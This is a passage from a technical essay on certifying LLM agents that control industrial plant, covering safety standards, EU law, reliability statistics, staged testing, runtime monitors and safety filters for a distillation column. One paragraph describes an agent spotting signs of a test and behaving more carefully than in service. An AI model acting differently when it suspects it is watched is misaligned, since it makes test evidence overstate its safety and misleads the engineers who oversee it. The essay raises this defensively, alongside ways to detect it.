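In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, Steimers and Bömer of the German accident insurers' research institute criticized a draft of the classification scheme. They objected that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is, so a model in the shut-off of a small boiler gets the same level as one in a refinery. The SIL already reflects that danger, which partly answers this objection. They also objected, more convincingly, that the technology classes depend only on compliance with functional safety standards, which barely address AI, and not on any feature of the technology. A class II label therefore means that someone has found suitable methods, but it does not help anyone find them.

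Ladkin argues that the report's description of AI fits control systems poorly. The report describes a model that takes inputs and returns something like a prediction, whereas an adaptive flight controller sends commands to actuators and then reacts to the results. The wording he quotes differs slightly from the published edition, and his analysis excludes LLMs. But his objection seems to apply to AI agents too, since they also issue commands and react to the results.

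### The specification meant to follow

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. The German project listing, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, describes requirements for the same three uses, to be read together with the functional safety standards. According to BSI, the series will also cover how security threats affect safety and include details specific to machine learning.

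According to ISO/IEC, Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The series does not appear to have been published yet, so a vendor who claims compliance with TS 22440 in autumn 2026 is probably referring to a draft. If the final text of IEC 61508 keeps the 2025 wording, class II software may depend on a specification that is not yet available.

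### Where a learned model conflicts with the standards

Safety arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system operates deterministically and that this operation is safe across all its functions, according to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution. That proof is difficult for a learned model. Development under IEC 61508 begins with a written specification of the software's safety requirements, which later checks refer back to, whereas a model is trained from examples or a score to maximise. Engineers often use a learned model because they can't write down the correct output for every situation, such as the right steam flow for every combination of feed, cooling and weather.

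Even where a requirement exists, reviewers cannot trace it through the design of a neural network. In a conventional program, they can follow "shut off the steam above 3.0 bar" to a module, a few lines of code and a test. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, and no group of them corresponds neatly to that requirement. Reviewers can check the code that does the arithmetic, but the network will still give bad answers if it was badly trained.

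Test coverage is also less informative for neural networks. The standards recommend measuring how much of a program's code the tests have run, such as the share of its branches, because faults often go unnoticed in code that no test has run. A neural network performs nearly the same arithmetic on every input, so a single test can run almost all of its code. Testers can try to cover different situations instead, but then someone must decide which differences matter. For example, low cooling on a hot day may or may not need a separate test from low cooling on a cold day, and testers can't determine this from the model's code.

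Changes are also harder to contain. After fixing a fault in conventional software, a team works out which modules the change affects and retests them, but retraining a model to fix one error can change its answers anywhere. The third edition of IEC 61508-3 adds requirements on regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change), which for a model could mean repeating every test. TR 5469 warns that if a model keeps learning in service, its behaviour gradually moves away from what the tests covered. Even a model that no longer learns can get worse as the plant changes, for example if the condenser becomes dirty. An LLM agent adds further sources of change, including the prompt, the documents it retrieves and the vendor's updates.

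IET concludes that developers will have to fill the gap with alternative safety arguments, and that no generally agreed norms for good practice exist yet.

### Why hardware gets a probability

Someone might object that the standards already accept some failures. A SIL 1 function may fail in up to one demand in ten, so if tests show that a model fails less often, it may not matter whether its design is traceable. The history of programmable controllers lends this objection some support. They are now routine in safety systems, but in the 1980s many engineers doubted that they belonged in protection systems at all. Lundteigen lists their reasons, which resemble concerns about AI today: software was less transparent than relays, its faults could stay hidden for long periods, people could change it too easily, and the development methods were immature.

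A pressure sensor that wears out at a known rate will do so at about the same rate whether or not the cooling has failed, but a model's error rate depends on its inputs. A model could give good answers through years of normal running and the wrong answer every time low cooling coincides with an unusual feed. Its average error rate would be tiny, even though it was always wrong in the conditions where it was needed. Duplicate sensors help because they seldom wear out together. Running an LLM twice doesn't bring the same benefit, even though its output varies, because both runs can misinterpret the input in the same way.

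Programmable controllers also gained acceptance largely because engineers developed ways to specify, review and test software. Learned models might gain acceptance the same way, but equivalent methods don't yet exist for the largest models.

The objection is partly right, because a failure probability would be meaningful if engineers knew how often each kind of situation arose and tested the model on a fair sample of them. Ladkin accepts that statistical evaluation is possible in theory but calls it controversial for safety-related software. It would also take very many tests at the higher SILs.

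### How law gives the standards force

A standard binds an operator mostly through laws, contracts and insurance. In the United States, the workplace safety agency OSHA requires owners of many hazardous processes to follow recognised and generally accepted good engineering practice, and owners commonly show this by complying with the American version of IEC 61511. In the UK, as IET explains, authorities normally accept conformity with standards as a demonstration of safety, and a developer can argue from first principles where no standard exists. Arguing from first principles is probably the realistic option for most agents. Grid operators in North America must also follow NERC's reliability standards, and trading firms must follow MiFID II in Europe or the SEC's rules in the United States.

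The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI directly. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and an industrial agent can enter that class in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including use as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess.

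The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Its preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for it to function, such as water pressure monitoring. A grid agent that disconnected overloaded lines to protect them would probably qualify. An agent that carries out planned switching is harder to classify. It runs the network, which suggests that it falls outside this class, but a wrong command could electrocute a line worker. An operator in doubt would be wise to treat it as high-risk.

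The column's steam agent is probably not high-risk, because Annex III does not list chemical production among its infrastructure uses. The vessel falls under EU law on pressure equipment, so a model inside its over-pressure protection could be high-risk as part of a product, but the steam agent is not part of that protection.

The EU AI Act does not list trading in any high-risk class, even if a trading agent could lose a bank's capital in a morning. The financial entries in Annex III cover assessing individuals' creditworthiness, including for small loans, and pricing life and health insurance.

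The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify a failure rate. For critical infrastructure, providers assess conformity themselves, without an outside body. A declaration of conformity is therefore much weaker evidence of reliability than a SIL certificate and could not replace one.

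The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The EU Machinery Regulation applies earlier, from 20 January 2027. It covers robots, presses and compressors, but not distillation columns, which don't meet its definition of a machine. Under the regulation, software can be a safety component. If a safety component has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, an independent body must assess it before sale. Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether this phrase covers a model that stops learning before delivery.

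Before the Omnibus, a machine with such a component would have had to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk duties. Under the political agreement behind the Omnibus, AI in machinery follows the machinery rules, and the European Commission can add AI requirements to them. Manufacturers should check the final text, because some details will depend on what the Commission adds.

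### The nuclear regulators' paper

Nuclear regulators have long demanded evidence about very rare failures. In September 2024 the British, American and Canadian regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which creates no new requirements. The paper advises developers to judge an AI system by the consequences of its failure and by its autonomy. It also advises them to start from existing nuclear safety practice, because current nuclear standards do not address the particular properties of AI. Other topics include system architecture, human factors, management over the system's life and the safety case.

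A month later, the Southwest Research Institute completed a review for the US nuclear regulator that identified where existing rules might not fit AI. Neither document creates a certificate that a reactor operator could apply for. Anyone who wanted to use an agent in a nuclear plant would still have to persuade the regulator with a case specific to that plant and state how often the agent might fail.

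## Setting a failure target and finding out whether tests can show it

The target for an agent's failure rate should be based on the harm the agent could cause, regardless of what rate it seems able to achieve. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that engineers usually decide how much risk the whole plant may carry and then work out from that how reliable the computer must be.

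### From a tolerable accident to a target

The column's agent actively controls the steam, so its target is a failure rate rather than a probability of failure on demand (PFD). If the owner will tolerate one release of flammable vapour from over-pressure in 1,000 years, and allots half of that to the agent and half to all other causes, the agent's share is one release in 2,000 years, or 0.0005 a year.

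A release requires the agent to cause a dangerous excursion and the protection system to fail at the same time. A dangerous excursion means that the pressure reaches 3.0 bar when it would not have done so at a steady 10 tonnes of steam an hour. With the PFD of 0.005 from the previous section's example, the agent may cause at most 0.0005 ÷ 0.005 = 0.1 dangerous excursions a year. If it caused one a year, the owner could expect a release about every 200 years.

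A rate of 0.1 a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour. That is just above the lowest rate an owner can claim for an ordinary control system under IEC 61511, so a stricter target would bring this owner little extra credit.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

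(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a system runs continuously, the probability of no failure in time T is e^(−λT), where λ is the failure rate, and the same steps give an upper bound on λ of about 3/T.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Evidence needed, with no failures |
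|---|---|
| PFD of at most 0.01 | About 300 demands |
| At most 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour | 300,000 hours, or about 34 years |
| At most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour | 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years |
| At most one dangerous excursion a year on the column | About 3 column-years |
| At most 0.1 dangerous excursions a year on the column | About 30 column-years |

Ten similar columns could collect 30 column-years in three years. But an agent that only just met the target of 0.1 excursions a year would have a 5% chance of completing them without an excursion. It would need a true rate near 0.01 a year to have about a three-in-four chance of passing. A single excursion during the test would raise the requirement from 30 column-years to about 47.

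### What the rule assumes

The calculation holds only if the test conditions match those in service, the agent doesn't change, and the trials are independent. All three assumptions are hard to defend for an LLM agent.

Littlewood and Strigini emphasize that a program is reliable only in a particular environment, and that test results from one selection of cases don't predict how it will do on another. Three years without a failure, all with mild summers, would therefore be little evidence of how it will perform in a heatwave. A bridge builder can test a bridge with a heavier load than it will ever carry, but software usually has no equivalent load to increase, because it fails on particular combinations of events. For an LLM agent, the conditions also include the text it reads, so a new template for maintenance notes changes them. The agent also changes the conditions itself when it cuts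 steam, which moves the column into states that the operators seldom used.

The agent may also change before testing is finished. A vendor could retire a hosted model well before anyone has collected three column-years, let alone 30, and the plant's own engineers will want to edit the prompt. Strictly, each change restarts the count. A team can argue that the earlier evidence still applies after a small edit, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program.

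Independence is the easiest assumption to violate by accident. The agent can make 96 changes a day, or about 105,000 in three column-years, but these are not independent trials. Changes made 15 minutes apart share the same weather, feed and dirty condenser, and often the same misreading in the agent's context. Similarly, a trading desk that sends a million orders a day could collect three million orders without a failure in three days, all from one kind of market.

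### The classic arguments

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, but Part 7 states that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Two papers from 1993 explain how difficult it is.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

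They then asked whether debugging could shorten the wait. Reliability growth models use the failures found so far to predict how reliable a program will be after the next fix. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. On that trend, the program would need 23 fixes, and finding the last of those bugs would alone take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that such curves flatten because frequent faults show up early and leave the rare ones behind. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

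Both papers also reject the idea that running separately written programs side by side justifies multiplying their small failure probabilities. An input that makes one version fail is probably difficult, so the other version is more likely than usual to fail on it too. The same argument applies to two LLMs from different vendors, which may both fail on the same unusual combination of feed and weather.

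Littlewood and Strigini also consider an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run without failure for a time t₀. For this observer, the probability that the program will survive a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). After three clean column-years, the chance of an excursion within the next three years would still be 50%, and the chance within the next year 25%. Knowing the development method helps less than one might hope. If a method had succeeded in all eight previous uses, an observer with no other information should give it a 90% chance of succeeding again.

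The failure rate a team can establish for software depends on the system and on how much testing the team can do. These papers are sometimes misread as proof that nobody can establish a useful rate. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini rejected the fixed limits, such as a PFD of 10⁻⁴, that others had attributed to them. The column's target is thousands of times less strict than those for aircraft, and 30 column-years of testing is expensive but possible. For this agent, the assumptions are more likely to be the weak point than the amount of testing.

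### Using earlier evidence

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate is before the tests begin, and updates it with the results. Under one simple prior, earlier evidence counts as extra failure-free running. If records from similar columns were worth 27 failure-free column-years, three more would be enough to support the target of 0.1 failures a year. The argument then depends on the figure of 27, which someone has to justify for a different column and perhaps a different version of the model.

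Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the temptation to invent such a number. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a 90% chance that the PFD is below 0.001. The method then searches every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the least favourable result. This may well demand more testing than a conventional analysis. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many demands a program must handle to justify a 99% chance of handling the next 46 as well:

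| Failures seen | All PFDs equally likely at the start | Partial beliefs, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 demands | 46,861 demands |
| 1 | 9,229 demands | 52,320 demands |

The partial beliefs in the right-hand column come from the same prior as the middle column, but the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the PFD is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or above one in 10,000. The tenfold difference therefore comes from leaving out detail that nobody could justify. With vaguer partial beliefs, a single failure can make the claim impossible to support, however many successes follow.

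Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright that recommends keeping a failure in the record after a fix and assuming that the fix changed nothing. This is harsher than fixing the prompt and starting the count again from zero, which a team may want to do.

The method helps most when the assessor can argue that the software might have no faults, because a long run without failures then strengthens that belief. An assessor could argue this for a short, formally checked shut-off program, but hardly anyone would claim that an LLM has no input that leads to a dangerous answer.

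Salako and Muhammad's calculation still assumes independent trials with a constant failure probability, and they note that small departures from this can matter a great deal. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) dropped the independence assumption and found that an assessor who begins with too little confidence can end up less confident after a long run of successes. They also found that a record with no failures can sometimes support a weaker claim than a record with a few. A plausible reason is that a long run without failures may show only that the tests were alike.

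### Why the same input gives different outputs

An agent is repeatable if the same input always produces the same output, and correct if its output is right. People often discuss LLM variability as though it were the main obstacle to certification.

An LLM writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the output should be identical every time. In Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

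The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. One user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. If two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed random seed doesn't help, because it controls only the random choice of tokens.

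These differences can grow larger in longer outputs. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. The contest has 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. Overall scores can be much steadier. In *MemCode* (2026), the scores from six repeats of a memory test were within 0.84 percentage points of each other, or 13 questions out of 1,540.

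Engineers can now remove most of this variation if they control the server. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a newer method, LLM-42, that adds overhead only to requests that need identical output. A plant that rents its model through a vendor's interface can't make these changes itself.

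### Why identical output would not be enough

A program that set the steam to 11 tonnes an hour whatever happened would be perfectly repeatable, but repeatability doesn't prevent systematic failures or supply the written specification or traceable design that IEC 61508 requires. The failures would still look random to the operators. Butler and Finelli point out that a program with a fixed flaw fails at unpredictable times because its inputs arrive unpredictably. Inputs also rarely repeat exactly. A pressure reading of 2.01 bar instead of 2.00 is a new input, and getting the same output every time at 2.00 doesn't show what the program will do at 2.01.

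Repeatability reduces the testing needed and makes accidents easier to investigate. A repeatable agent needs one run from each test state. If a variable agent proposes a dangerous increase in 1% of runs from some state, a single run will miss the problem 99 times in 100. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 clean runs to rule out a rate above 1% in that state alone.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, ten times each, at temperature 1.0. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1, but the values they passed to those tools were less similar, at 0.69. Different tool sequences were associated with wrong results, while different values were mostly harmless, since "Alice" and "alice" find the same contact. The column's agent has one tool and passes it one number, so nearly all of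 its variation would be in that number, which is therefore the number to compare between runs. Unlike a change in capitalization, a change from 10.2 to 10.8 tonnes of steam changes what the agent does to the column.

Pass/fail results can also hide differences between runs. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran each simulated clinical task five times with identical inputs. With the less stable of two small models, at a temperature of 0.7, the orders differed across the five runs in all 43 tasks where the agent ordered anything. In 28 of them, a coded value, a dose or the substance to measure changed. In 22 of the 43, all five runs still failed the benchmark. These were compressed models with low pass rates, so the figures don't carry over to stronger ones. But plant engineers should log and compare the setpoints from each run, as well as whether it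 passed.

### A staged release

No single kind of test covers everything, so a cautious operator can give the agent access in stages. The criteria below are examples for the column, and another site would need its own.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Criterion for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Whether the agent reads real records correctly and proposes sensible changes | What the column would have done after a different setpoint | No dangerous proposal at 3,000 past decision points from all seasons |
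| Simulation | How the agent handles rare and dangerous states, including the effects of its own actions | Anything the simulator leaves out | No dangerous excursion in 300 varied cooling failures |
| Hardware in the loop (real controllers and gateway, simulated column) | Timing, units, lost messages and stale readings | How the real column responds | No setpoint outside the permitted limits reaches the steam controller in 300 injected faults |
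| Shadow running (live data, but no connection to the valve) | How the agent handles current conditions | The effects of its own changes | 90 days, with no dangerous proposal |
| Narrow live authority | The complete loop with real consequences | Rare events, unless it lasts for years | One column-year between 9.8 and 10.2 tonnes an hour with no dangerous excursion |

The grid equivalent of the hardware stage might use the simulator on which dispatchers train, while trading venues already require conformance tests for algorithms.

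Replaying past records is easy, but they contain few emergencies. A year of records might hold 35,000 decision points and only 40 cooling shortfalls. If the agent proposes nothing dangerous in any of those 40, the 95% upper bound on its chance of making a dangerous proposal in a shortfall is still about 7%, however well it performs in normal conditions.

Simulation can fill that gap. If the agent gets through 300 simulated cooling failures without an excursion, that bounds the chance of one at 1% per failure. If the real plant loses cooling about once a year, cooling failures would cause at most 0.01 excursions a year, which would otherwise take about 300 column-years to show. Simulating 30 full column-years is also feasible. That takes about a million decisions, and at ten seconds each, 100 copies of the agent could finish in a little over a day. The 0.01 figure covers only cooling failures,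 though, and even a total across all simulated causes would omit any that nobody thought to simulate.

Shadow running tends to persuade managers because the data are real, but 90 days is a short trial. Even if it yields 8,640 proposals, the most it can, and none is dangerous, the 95% upper bound is still about three dangerous proposals per 90 days, or 12 a year. Shadow running is better at finding mundane faults, such as a sensor that reports in different units after maintenance.

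It also requires engineers to decide what to tell the agent. The clinical benchmark that Bellibatlu and colleagues used reported success for orders that it never carried out. If the column's agent receives a false confirmation, it will see that the steam flow hasn't changed and may conclude that the valve is stuck. Engineers can avoid this by telling it after each proposal which setpoint the operator actually used. But each proposal then tests only one decision, so errors that build up over several of the agent's own changes won't appear.

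### When the simulator is wrong or the agent notices the test

Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011, but the doubt is then about the test equipment and the "oracle", the person or program that decides whether each answer was right. If engineers think there is a 10% chance that the simulator is badly wrong near 3.0 bar, a million clean runs won't remove that 10%. They have to compare the simulator with the plant, and might require it to predict the pressure to within 0.1 bar in every recorded cooling disturbance that they didn't use to build it. Even then, they will have little data near the trip, because a well-run column has spent almost no time there. An automatic judge needs checking too. *MemCode* lists its judge's borderline decisions among the possible sources of variation between runs.

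A test can also mislead because the system behaves differently during it. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and behave differently when they were being tested. An LLM agent could do the same without being deliberately programmed to, because the text it reads may contain signs of a test, such as round numbers, a plant with no history, or four cooling failures in one afternoon. If the agent is more careful when those signs are present, clean test runs overstate how safely it will behave in service, and adding runs doesn't correct the error.

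Engineers can make this less likely by giving simulated data the noise, gaps and untidy notes of the real plant, and by not telling the agent whether its output is connected. They can also compare its choices in closely matched simulated and live states. If it chooses an average of 10.1 tonnes in simulation and 10.6 in the same conditions live, the simulated results shouldn't count until someone has found out why. A close match is reassuring about ordinary states, but not about emergencies that have never happened on the real column.

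Live running is the only stage without a simulated part, but it produces evidence slowly. After one column-year without an excursion, the 95% upper bound is still three excursions a year. With a protection PFD of 0.005, that means one release in about 67 years. The owner therefore can't use the agent's record to justify even the narrow band. Before the agent gets any band, engineers still need the previous section's calculation, which assumes the worst setpoint within that band.

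## Surrounding the agent with independent limits and a fallback

Even after a clean year on the live column, the owner can't show that the agent is reliable enough to keep the pressure safe. When engineers can't certify a component, they usually leave it outside the safety function and certify what surrounds it. On the column, the agent proposes steam setpoints, while conventional equipment determines whether a setpoint reaches the steam controller and what happens if the pressure climbs. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) states the principle as a rule that the LLM never holds execution authority. This doesn't make the agent more reliable, but the owner no longer has to know how often it is wrong, provided the surrounding equipment can cope with every wrong setpoint the agent could propose.

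### The Simplex architecture

In runtime assurance, a simpler, verified monitor checks a complex controller and hands control to a verified fallback. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed as a safe way to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail a working example, the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

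| Part | F-16 with Auto GCAS | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Complex controller | The pilot | The LLM agent |
| Verified monitor | Predicts the path of a recovery and compares it with a terrain map | Compares the pressure with a fixed limit |
| Verified fallback | Roll to wings level and pull up | Cut the steam setpoint to 9 tonnes an hour |
| Switching rule | Take over when the predicted path, plus a buffer, meets the ground | Take over above 2.2 bar |

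The monitor doesn't need to know how the complex controller reaches its decisions. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the monitor therefore gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to verify it again when the controller changes. This is a large advantage when an agent's vendor updates the model every few months. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that engineers using runtime assurance still need some confidence in the controller itself.

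ASTM F3269 was the first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft from the American standards body ASTM. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as placing most of the burden of proof on the monitor, the fallback and the switching logic. The standard also allows several fallbacks, such as one for avoiding the ground and one for avoiding other aircraft, but the switching logic must then choose between them. An industrial plant can use the same design, but a drone standard will do little to convince a process safety assessor that the plant is safe.

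TR 5469 is closer to the plant's own standards. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three patterns from a draft of the report, and the published version has a clause on each. In the back-up pattern, a detector switches from the model to a conventional function, which may do nothing. In the supervision pattern, a conventional function keeps the model's actions within a safe subset. The redundancy pattern, in which several models vote, is for cases where nobody knows a safe back-up or a safe subset. Under the draft, those models should differ in ways such as their teams, training data, sensors and hardware. The column has both a back-up and a safe subset, so it doesn't need a vote among LLMs.

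*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) is more cautious, calling it an open question how to adapt ideas such as Simplex to LLM agents, whose failures come from faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors. This seems too pessimistic for an agent that outputs one number, because the monitor can check the number and ignore the reasoning. The problem remains for an agent with a general command line, since nobody can write down which of its possible actions are safe.

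### Computing the switching boundary

The monitor has to act before the system reaches its limit. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that break no rule now from the smaller set of states from which the fallback can still prevent a violation. A car about to hit a wall at full speed hasn't broken the rule against collisions, but its brakes can no longer help. At each step, a Simplex monitor predicts the next state under the proposed command and applies this rule:

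command applied = proposed command, if the predicted state is in the safe set; otherwise, the fallback's command

For the car, the safe set follows from the braking distance, v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At 20 metres a second and a deceleration of 5 metres a second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes take a second to respond, the car travels another 20 metres first, so the monitor has to switch to braking at least 60 metres from the wall.

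On the column, the fallback's recovery time plays the part of the braking distance. Suppose that each tonne of steam an hour beyond what the condenser can handle raises the pressure by 0.1 bar a minute, and that engineers design the fallback for an excess of one tonne. The pressure reading may be a minute old, the valve takes a minute to move, and the column keeps producing surplus vapour for another five minutes. With 0.1 bar for measurement error, the boundary is:

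3.0 − (0.1 × 7) − 0.1 = 2.2 bar

The 2.2 bar limit in the agent's brief could have come from this calculation. With an excess of two tonnes, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.5 bar, which is below the normal pressure of 2.0 bar, so the fallback would have to run all the time. The fallback can therefore handle only slow upsets, and the protection system has to handle a large loss of cooling.

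Engineers can calculate the boundary in advance, as here, or have the monitor simulate the fallback from the current state at each check, as Auto GCAS does. Simulation handles changing conditions better but gets less accurate the further ahead it runs.

Designers must also decide when the agent gets control back. If the monitor returns control as soon as the pressure drops to 2.19 bar, the agent may raise the steam again, and control could alternate between the agent and the fallback for hours. A latched monitor keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as 30 minutes below 2.1 bar and an operator's consent. For a slow process like distillation, latching is probably better.

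### Filtering individual actions

A Simplex monitor replaces the controller, while an action filter checks each command and blocks or changes only the bad ones. The simplest filters are range and rate limits like those in the column's gateway. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a fuller set for an LLM agent on a real test plant that dries air with commercial industrial equipment. All of the agent's setpoint changes pass through the same code, which checks, in order:

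- whether the agent may write to this point at all
- whether the value is within its range
- whether a person has recently written to the plant
- whether the change respects limits on step size, hourly change, cumulative change and waiting time

The code then writes the value, reads it back and logs the command. The column's gateway lacks two of these checks. It would let the agent overwrite a change an operator made a minute earlier, and it doesn't limit the total movement in a day.

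Fixed limits are easy to test but contain no knowledge of the process. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an LLM agent operates a machine that coats mirrors, and server-side limits protect the machine. These limits do not show whether the coating will be good, so the researchers judge that separately.

Shielding comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving scores. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) explains that a shield monitors or corrects unsafe actions so that the program obeys rules about events over time. A rule for the column might be "after any increase, make no further increase until the pressure has been steady for 15 minutes". The shield can also operate during training, so the program doesn't have to cause accidents in order to learn. But a program trained behind a shield may never learn to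 avoid the actions that the shield blocks, which makes removing the shield later dangerous. An LLM agent has usually had no training on the plant, so its shield only filters actions at runtime, using a record of earlier events.

Control barrier functions suit systems that move continuously. Let x be the state and u the command, with the state changing at the rate f(x) + g(x)u. Engineers choose a function h that is zero or positive in every safe state, so h measures the remaining margin. It is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, some available command satisfies:

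L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x))

The left-hand side is the rate at which the margin changes, the sum of the system's own contribution (first term) and the command's (second term). On the right, α is an increasing function that equals zero when the margin is zero. The inequality therefore limits how fast the margin may shrink. This limit tightens as the margin falls, and at the boundary the margin may not shrink at all. A filter built on this inequality picks the permitted command closest to the one proposed. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes this as the core mechanism for adjusting an LLM's commands before they reach an actuator.

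For the column, the state is the pressure p, and the margin is h = 3.0 − p. The pressure rises at 0.1 × (s − c) bar a minute, where s is the steam flow and c is the flow whose vapour the condenser can handle at that moment. If α(h) is 0.05h, the inequality becomes:

s ≤ c + 0.5 × (3.0 − p)

| Pressure (bar) | Condenser can handle (tonnes an hour) | Highest steam flow allowed (tonnes an hour) |
|---|---|---|
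| 2.0 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 2.6 | 10 | 10.2 |
| 3.0 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 2.2 | 8 | 8.4 |

In the bottom row, the answer is below the agent's band of 9 to 11 tonnes, so the filter has no permitted setpoint. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a filter needs feasible corrective actions, fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. The estimates are also a problem here, because no instrument measures c. Engineers would estimate it from the cooling-water flow, and a dirty condenser would make the estimate too high.

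Filters can also disrupt a controller that was stable without them. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists possible effects including endless cycling, runaway trajectories and getting stuck in an unwanted state. Plain limits are probably enough for the column, and a technician can check them more easily. Barrier functions are more useful for faster equipment such as robots.

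### What the layers are worth

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates whether a plant has enough protection against a particular accident. Under IEC's guidance for process plants, the team starts with the harmful event and its severity, then lists each cause and how often it occurs. The team multiplies each cause's frequency by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of every independent layer that could stop the event, and compares the result with the frequency the owner will tolerate.

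The column's owner tolerates 5 × 10⁻⁴ releases a year caused by the controller that sets the steam. Reversing the previous section's calculation, the team starts with the frequency of dangerous excursions and works out how reliable the trip at 3.0 bar must be. If a conventional controller causes 0.1 excursions a year, the trip needs a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻³. Three column-years without a dangerous excursion would let the owner assume a rate of one a year for the agent, and the trip would then need a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴, ten times lower.

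| What sets the steam | Excursions a year | PFD the trip needs | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional control | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 2 |
| Agent, no other layer | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
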